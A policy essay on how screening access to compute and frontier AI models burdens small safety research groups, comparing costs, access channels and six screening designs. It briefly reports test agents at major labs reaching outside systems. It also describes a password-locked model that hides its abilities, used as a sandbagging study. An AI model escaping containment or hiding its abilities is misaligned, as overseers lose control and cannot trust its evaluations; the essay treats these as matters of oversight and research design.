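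- A measurement of a new model's most dangerous abilities is most useful in its first months, before an open model has caught up.
- An attempt to reproduce a developer's published safety results needs the same model, and often the same version.
- A study of how a developer's monitoring responds to misuse needs the developer's service, because an open model on a private machine has no such monitoring.

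Waiting for open models to catch up doesn't help much with these. If open models lag by four months, one as capable as Claude Fable 5 would have appeared in early October, about two weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. A group relying on open models would always have been studying abilities that the public had been using for months.

Open-weight models protect small groups doing general research fairly well against a loss of compute. They also limit how far screening can concentrate use, since a start-up can build on a slightly weaker open model. They give the least protection to groups that check a particular company's product.

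### Price, scarcity and screening

The cost of a project largely determines whether screening or money is the bigger obstacle. The table uses H100 rental at $3 an hour and the query prices from NAIRR's example request, and leaves out staff time.

| Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Asking a closed model 10,000 questions | $100 |
| 250 attempts by a closed model to break into practice networks | $2,875 |
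| 5,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning | $15,000 |
| One month on 64 H100s | $138,000 |
| A training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | $21 million |

A university group could easily afford the 10,000 questions. If something stops that project, it will probably be a model's refusals, a suspended account or a rejected application for vetted access. Almost no small group can raise $21 million for a training run, and frontier models generally need more compute than that buys, so few small groups get far enough to be screened.

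Scarcity adds to the price. Advanced chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Anthropic reports in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, contrasts frontier models with ordinary software, which a company can supply to another customer at very little extra cost. Each query to a frontier model uses scarce chips, so giving one customer access can mean rationing another. A developer may therefore turn down a small group to protect its capacity, even if it has no objection to the research.

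Marciniak describes how this advantage builds on itself. Compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. This cycle doesn't depend on suppliers refusing safety projects. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with it. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion a year later, while the cost of serving customers rose to only $2.38 billion.

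The effect on small groups also depends on the type of screen. Size thresholds miss them almost entirely, since even a job on 64 H100s would use only about 8% of the 12-million-TPP threshold in the November export rule. Subject flags apply at any scale and can stop a $100 test. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, and recommend excluding small-scale compute from such controls. They also acknowledge that narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute. A government that followed their advice would spare small groups from compute controls, but might still screen research by subject to catch those narrow models, which would burden small groups again.

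Screening has a tiny effect on building frontier models compared with price. It has a moderate effect on using them, mostly in biology and cybersecurity. Screening can easily be the main obstacle to outside tests of closed models, because so many of these tests are cheap.

### When users leave monitored channels

Screening also changes where people do their work. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models this choice. Users can get AI through governed channels, which society can monitor, or ungoverned ones, which it can't. The main variable is the relative cost of each channel. Governments and companies change it through export restrictions, licences and hardware controls, and users respond by moving between channels. The framework distinguishes policies that steer users as intended from those that achieve little and those that backfire by speeding up uncontrolled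 spread.

A simplified calculation for one group illustrates the choice:

cost of the governed channel = price of queries + cost of screening

cost of the ungoverned channel = price of chips + cost of set-up + value lost by using a weaker model

The group switches to an open-weight model when using the closed model through the governed channel costs more. For the 250 hacking attempts in the table, the closed model costs $2,875 in queries and $3,600 in paperwork (60 hours at $60 an hour), for a total of $6,475. An open-weight model costs $1,500 for 500 hours of rented H100 time and $2,400 for 40 hours of set-up, for a total of $3,900. The group will stay with the closed model only if its better performance is worth at least the $2,575 difference. If the paperwork took ten hours, the closed model would cost $3,475 in total and the group would have no financial reason to switch.

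In this example, a restriction works as intended if legitimate groups accept the paperwork and a dangerous user has no good alternative. It achieves little if the dangerous user would have chosen an open model anyway. It backfires if it drives away so many legitimate groups that they improve the open tools for everyone. If their shared scripts and guides cut the set-up from 40 hours to 10, an attacker saves as much time as a researcher. The developer also can no longer see what the groups that left are doing.

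People look for other channels when a company blocks them, as the user with the chikungunya project did after Claude refused to help. But one case can't show how many users a given restriction would drive away, and a formal model can't estimate that without data on what users would pay to stay.

A group testing one company's safeguards cannot switch to an unscreened source, because only the company can supply the model. The group must accept the burden of screening or drop the project. Screening of this kind therefore reduces outside testing rather than shifting it to open models. It also does nothing to stop an attacker for whom an open model is good enough.

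### The case for fewer holders

A restriction may be intended to concentrate capability. If a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, giving it to a few careful organisations is safer than giving it to thousands of unknown quality.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains why this problem tends to grow. Once a developer has shown that something is possible, better chips, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge make it cheaper to copy. Falling costs give more actors a reason to acquire the capability, because each compares the cost with what the capability is worth to it. In an invented example, a capability costs $10 million to reproduce and the cost halves every year. A criminal group that values it at $1 million has no reason to pay for it in the first three years, but after four years the cost is $625,000. Restrictions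 can only delay that group, but the delay can give others time to prepare.

Defenders can use such a delay. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a bank and an attacker, both looking for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one. If the bank gets the AI model early, it can remove flaws before the attack begins. Its effort depends on how much it would have to pay for a breach. Making the bank fully liable isn't always best, because an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry, and the extra spending on defence can exceed the benefit.

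This is a good argument for temporary concentration in cyber-security, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing follows the same logic. The argument is weaker for biology, since nobody can repair human immune systems the way a bank repairs software. The bank in the model is also an obvious choice for early access, whereas a two-person start-up that might find flaws the bank had missed would probably have to wait with everyone else.

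*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy research organisation, accepts that keeping out malicious users may be part of the answer but considers today's restrictions excessive. It argues that they concentrate power in a few Silicon Valley companies while governments underfund the work of making computer systems harder to attack. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, a British defence research institute, adds that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in decisions about access. It also warns that attention to frontier models may crowd out basic measures such as better login controls and protection against phishing.

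More spending on defence would be useful whether or not access stays restricted, so these objections don't show that opening up the models would be safe. They do weaken the claim that restriction gains time, because the delay helps little if nobody uses it to repair anything.

The test incidents of 2026 give both sides some support. Agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems, in some cases because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test. People who want fewer holders can reasonably point out that containment can fail at each additional tester. If each tester independently had a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 5% with five testers and about 40% with fifty.

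However, all of these agents were being tested at large companies, so limiting access to large companies would not have prevented the incidents. Those companies presumably run far more agent tests than anyone else, so the incidents are not evidence that small groups would do better. They do show that a well-known company can fail to seal its test environment. A supplier would not have found the fault that caused the incidents by checking the tester's identity and research subject.

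The response to such an incident can also concentrate testing in large developers. Anthropic's July halt stopped outside testers whether or not they had made a mistake. A developer can resume its own paused work when it chooses, but outside evaluators have to wait for the developer to decide.

### Safety compute inside a developer

If small groups lose access, large developers could in principle do more of the safety research themselves. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, although Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels covering a single week. If the same share applied to all of the $5.93 billion spent on training, research and internal use over six months, about $356 million would have gone to safety. That amount would pay for more than 7,000 of the largest grants that Thinking Machines Lab offered to outside safety researchers.

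Many people want this share to grow. Gan asks whether the extra compute should come from a developer's customers or from its research on making models more capable. The model behind the answer divides one developer's compute into three shares:

capability research + safety research + customers = 100%

At the start, these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The speed of progress depends on the square root of the compute in capability research, so halving that share cuts the speed to about 71% of what it was. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers every later risk. Half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share:

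relative speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising the safety share to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by about 36%. A regulator then looks for the division that makes a catastrophe least likely, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

The scenario covers 18 months of very rapid progress and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Taking compute from customers at a constant rate lowers that chance to about 58%, and taking most of the compute early lowers it to 51%. Gan presents these as results for one scenario built from other people's risk judgments, not as forecasts. If the starting chance is 25%, taking most of the compute early lowers the chance to 14%.

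Where extra safety compute should come from depends partly on how much compute already goes into capability research. Above a share of 64%, slowing that research is the better source, whatever customers could do with the chips it frees. Gan takes Anthropic's figure of at least 73% as a sign that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. Without free users, the minimum falls to 66%, and that still includes the company's everyday use of Claude, so the true research share could well be below 64%.

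This choice affects small groups because outside researchers who query a model are among its customers. In Gan's scenario, a constant cut lowers customers' share of compute from 45% to about 35%. The best two-stage version lowers it to 24% in the early stage, when safety learning is most valuable. Total compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so growth would offset the smaller cut in about two months and the larger one in five to six. Until then, a developer might ration queries while its own safety team expanded, and a larger share of all safety testing would happen inside the company even though no one had flagged an outside project.

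Under the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to let independent auditors assess the controls on their models. Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research. Good auditors could replace some of the outside checking that screening discourages, but they would be assessing whether a company's controls work, and small groups often study questions that auditors are not hired to answer.

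### Independent checking

The argument that screening concentrates capability in large developers is strongest for independent checking of closed models. Outside tests are often cheap enough that money isn't the main obstacle, open-weight models can't stand in for the product under test, and the results may reflect badly on the company that grants access. Even a developer acting in good faith can hinder outside red teams by setting a limit on policy violations that its own staff can ignore.

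Marciniak's review of AI concentration and human rights in the European Union argues that dependence on a provider puts people's rights most at risk when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. The review doesn't measure how often these conditions occur together, but they are a useful test here. A closed model used by millions of people is important, and only its provider can supply it for testing. Opacity and the chance of a review vary. Anthropic doesn't reply to applicants it rejects for credits, whereas OpenAI accepts appeals against suspensions, though it decides those appeals itself.

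Checking also depends on people, and some of them are moving to the developers. Frazier and Chandar report that friends and colleagues have left academic posts at universities including Stanford and the University of Texas, though they don't count departures. They warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Pay and the chance to work on the newest models probably matter more than screening in most of these decisions. But for a safety researcher who has spent months waiting for permission to test a model, a job at the company that makes it is an obvious way to get access. The researcher can then run tests that no university could, but the employer decides which results to publish.

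## Ways to screen research without shutting out small groups

Safety researchers would have less reason to join a large developer if outsiders could get compute and models after checks proportionate to the risk. Six screening designs are meant to make this possible. Suppliers have tried few of them on AI safety research, so most figures for their speed and cost are estimates.

### Review that grows with the request

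In its August 2022 response to the UK's *Future of compute review*, GovAI proposed that if the government created a fund to give researchers compute, applicants for larger awards should face more review of whether they were foreseeing and preventing the risks of their models. GovAI reasoned that training compute is a useful proxy for a system's performance, and that more capable systems can do more good and more harm.

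GovAI set no compute thresholds for risk review. A scheme could, for example, exempt requests under 10,000 GPU-hours, require a one-page risk statement for requests up to 100,000, and send larger ones to outside reviewers. A university group requesting 5,000 GPU-hours for a fine-tuning study would then be exempt. If the review would have taken 20 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, the group would save $1,200.

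Small projects can still be dangerous. In an example from GovAI's response, scientists set a drug-discovery model to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it generated several that it rated as more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. A scheme that looked only at size would probably let a project like that through. Applicants could also split a large project into small requests, so the scheme would have to add up everything a project receives.

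The UK's published Future of Compute Review did not include graded review. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity and asked for graded review in the planned UK AI Research Resource (AIRR). The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a later call for time on the resource's Isambard-AI supercomputer, lists fit with a priority area, ambition, and previous use of GPUs for frontier research as criteria. None of these concerns how dangerous the research is, and the last favours groups that have already had compute.

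### Checks matched to the danger of the tool

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, sorts these tools into four levels of risk based on what they can do. People who want to download a whole model face a stricter check than people who query it through an API, because an API's host can monitor how they use the model and keep its safeguards in place.

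| Risk level | Example | Check before download | Check before API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in the laboratory | Email or phone, plus a link to a relevant institution or group | None |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | As for level 2, plus firmer proof of identity, a place in the scientific community and a reason for access | Same as a level 2 download |
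| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | As for level 3, plus evidence of a specific project that needs the tool | Same as a level 3 download |

A video call or a government ID could provide firmer proof of identity. Publications or conference attendance could show that someone belongs to the scientific community, but the host can accept a reasonable explanation instead. For level 4, the suggested evidence includes grant documents, institutional support, and a colleague at the same institution who knows about the project.

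Most tools should fall into the lower levels, so most users would face little or no checking. An API also supplies the compute to run the model and requires less technical skill. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the parameters. A biology start-up can therefore use only the hosted version.

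Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person to weigh each applicant's evidence, because automated checks are too rigid. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or facing intimidation over their research interests.

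A dangerous tool could also be rated at too low a level. There is no settled method for rating these tools, and many developers don't have a biosecurity expert to consult. Yassif writes that NTI will next define a set of risk tiers and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

The people who build the tools may object most. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that universities reward researchers for releasing code and parameters openly. Most committees wouldn't give the same credit for a restricted release, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host the tool. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting, which would solve the problem of hosting costs but not the loss of credit.

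### Protection for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to people who test their released models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would reinstate any that it suspended by mistake. Testers would have to test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

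This protection depends on what testers do, regardless of who employs them, so it suits independent researchers. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could otherwise withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

Suspensions are harder to prevent than lawsuits because the company has to distinguish testers from attackers while the tests are running. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or NAIRR could approve testers in advance. Or a company could publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline, explain its decisions and let outsiders review appeals. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

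A company's main reason to object is probably that an attacker could pose as a tester and do harm before anyone reviewed the case. Longpre and colleagues reply that a tester who broke the rules would lose the protection, so the company could still act against misuse. The legal promise they propose covers only civil claims, so a tester who gets a model to produce illegal images could still face prosecution.

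Since then, companies have mostly offered legal protection, and some of it covers only conventional security flaws, such as IBM's (2025) protection for "good faith security research". *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged such protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

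In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a broader standard (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, and waive some restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers sued by third parties over authorised work. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't have to adopt the standard.

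OpenAI and Anthropic had kept tighter control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network and assigned their work, which for some was only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic told researchers to do only what was needed to prove a flaw and to coordinate with the company before publishing it.

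The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside testing. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to comply with the AI Act, and the code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. The final text kept a requirement for independent external evaluation that some had discussed removing, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Under the safety chapter, signatories also commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow its conditions. A developer could satisfy much of this by working with a few established evaluators, so small groups still can't count on getting access.

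### Secure shared facilities

A secure shared facility lets outsiders run experiments on a model or dataset that never leaves the building. Health researchers already work in a similar way on OpenSAFELY, a British platform that runs their code on patient records and returns the results without giving them a copy of the records.

An AI facility would load a restricted model onto its own machines. Visitors would submit their experiments, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Carter and Butchello suggest something like this for the riskier biological tools, so that users could work with a model's parameters without being able to download them. An interpretability group could then study a closed model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

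The operator would need to trust visitors less, because they couldn't take the model home. They could even build a deliberately misaligned model, which would stay at the facility. But they could still leave with a reliable method for removing a safeguard. It might fit on one page, and the person checking the results might not recognise it. A burglar or hacker who got into the facility would also find several restricted models in one place.

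The main objection is cost, because someone has to pay for the chips, the security and the staff who check results. Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected even an ordinary hosting platform to be expensive. Interviewees at American national laboratories were confident that they could host very large biological models, but a US government platform could be hard for some foreign researchers to join. The technology may also not be ready. In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks suppliers whether their ideas are concepts, prototypes or products they could deploy today.

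### One check for several suppliers

A group that uses NAIRR, a commercial cloud and a developer's model may have to pass three sets of checks. With shared vetting, a trusted body would check the group once and the suppliers would accept the result. If each set of checks takes 20 hours of staff time, this would save the group 40 hours, or $2,400 at $60 an hour.

Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, non-profits and NAIRR act as intermediaries for researchers testing AI models, as the University of Michigan has done for research on Meta's user data. Each organisation would approve its own researchers and give them access keys. A developer could trace misuse to the organisation that issued the key and hold it responsible. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders could also vouch for their grant holders. This might help people without a university post.

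In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of customer checks, like those banks use, for biological AI tools. They argue that filters on prompts and outputs are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do.

Shared vetting makes each mistake matter more because it applies at every supplier. Suppose three suppliers each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants and wrongly accept 10% of malicious ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. An honest applicant who tries all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused everywhere, while a malicious one has a 27% chance of getting in somewhere. With a single shared check that has the same error rates, both figures become 10%. That keeps out more malicious applicants, but it also excludes a hundred times as many honest researchers from every supplier, so the shared body would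 need a fast, independent appeal process.

Suppliers would also have to agree on what to check. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, called for cloud providers to verify their customers, mainly to keep Chinese organisations from renting restricted chips, as Shenzhen University had done through Amazon. A certificate designed for that purpose would confirm a customer's location and owners, but not whether an experiment was safe. Rival companies may be slow to trust each other's safety checks, given that OpenAI doesn't carry approval over between its own biology products.

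### Exemptions for universities

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. Later amendments placed the main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. A training run that size would cost about $210 million in rented H100 time, so hardly any university would need the exemption.

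The Act doesn't directly affect access to compute, because it doesn't require cloud providers to check research customers or oblige anyone to supply them. The EU's AI Act has a broader exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research, which doesn't depend on having a university post. But it also frees researchers only from legal duties, so a cloud provider can still refuse them under its own terms.

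An exemption would help more if it applied to a rule that blocks universities. If the November export rule exempted small university orders in the five countries where every advanced chip needs a licence, the department in Kuala Lumpur could buy its server without waiting for a licence. But a university might pass the chips, or time on them, to a restricted company. Start-ups and independent researchers could also fairly object that an exemption based on academic status would leave them out even if their work were no more dangerous than a university's.

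### One researcher under all six designs

Suppose an independent researcher has a $15,000 cloud credit, enough for about 5,000 hours on an H100, and wants to test whether a fine-tuned model hides its abilities. The researcher trains an open-weight model to fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a password, then tries to expose the hidden ability without the password. Better ways of doing this would help evaluators notice when a model underperforms on a safety test. The waiting times in the table are rough guesses and assume that suppliers have adopted each design.

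| Design | Does the work go ahead? | Likely wait | Misuse that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by amount | Yes, in the lowest tier | Hours to days | Small harmful projects, such as training a model to write phishing emails |
| Checks by danger | Yes, if the hidden ability is harmless. Otherwise it depends on proof of identity and purpose | None to a few weeks | Projects whose owners lie about the ability |
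| Good-faith protection | Yes, but the cloud provider must also agree to it | None | Harm done before anyone reviews the case |
| Secure facility | Only if it admits people without an institution | Weeks to months | Dangerous methods that a visitor remembers |
| Shared vetting | Yes, if a trusted body will vouch for the researcher | Weeks the first time, then about a day | Anything by a malicious person who passes once |
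| University exemption | It makes no difference, because the researcher has no university | Same as now | Harmful work by someone at an exempt university |

The choice of hidden ability matters more than the $15,000. A leaked copy of a model with hidden arithmetic skill would harm nobody, but one with hidden, detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses could help an attacker who found the password. NTI's framework covers only biological tools, but its logic would allow the arithmetic project without a check and might place the virus project at level 3 or 4. At level 4, the researcher would have trouble providing the suggested evidence, which mostly comes from funders and institutions.

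A model developer's promise to protect good-faith research also wouldn't stop a cloud provider from suspending the account of a researcher who runs a copy of the model on rented chips. HackerOne's standard covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The cloud provider would have to make a similar promise about its own service.

A secure facility would suit the virus project but seems excessive for work on arithmetic. The researcher may also be unable to use their credit there, because it is valid only with one cloud provider.

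A researcher in a small group would probably do best under a scheme that considered both the size and the danger of a project. The company would ask no questions about a project on arithmetic but would arrange a video call about one on viruses. If the call went badly, the researcher could appeal to someone outside the company. Someone could evade this screening by lying about wanting to study arithmetic, but for many small-scale harms, that person could already run an open model on a gaming card without asking anyone.

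### The records a scheme should publish

Even counting applications as well as awards isn't enough to show that a scheme treats small groups fairly. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. The applications average about 335,000 hours each, and their total is more than five times what the H100-class chips in NAIRR's catalogue could supply in a year. With that much demand, a scheme may have to refuse or cut many requests even if they are safe.

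Outsiders would need five records to separate the effect of screening from that of scarcity:

| Record | What the scheme should publish |
|---|---|
| Flags | How many requests and accounts it flagged, and whether for subject, compute, identity or behaviour |
| Refusals | How many it refused, cut or suspended, with shortage, safety and foreign-ownership rules counted separately |
| Appeals | How many people appealed, how many won, and how long they waited |
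| Time to decision | The median and the slowest tenth, for flagged and unflagged requests |
| Applicant size | All of these figures, split by the type and size of the applicant |

Differences in refusal rates by applicant size are easy to overlook. Suppose a scheme receives 700 applications from small groups and 300 from large organisations, and flags 10% of each. It then refuses 35 of the 70 flagged applications from small groups but only 3 of the 30 from large organisations. Small groups are five times as likely to be refused (5% against 1%), which the total of 38 refusals out of 1,000 doesn't show. Since both were flagged at the same rate, the difference arises after the flag. If 20 of the refused small groups appeal and 12 win, at least a third of the 35 refusals were mistakes.

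A screening scheme should count groups that withdraw after a flag as well as those it refuses. Otherwise, it could lower its refusal rate by asking questions until applicants give up. Publishing the exact trigger for each flag could help attackers avoid being flagged, but yearly totals would reveal little. A small scheme could combine several years of figures so that nobody can identify individual applicants.
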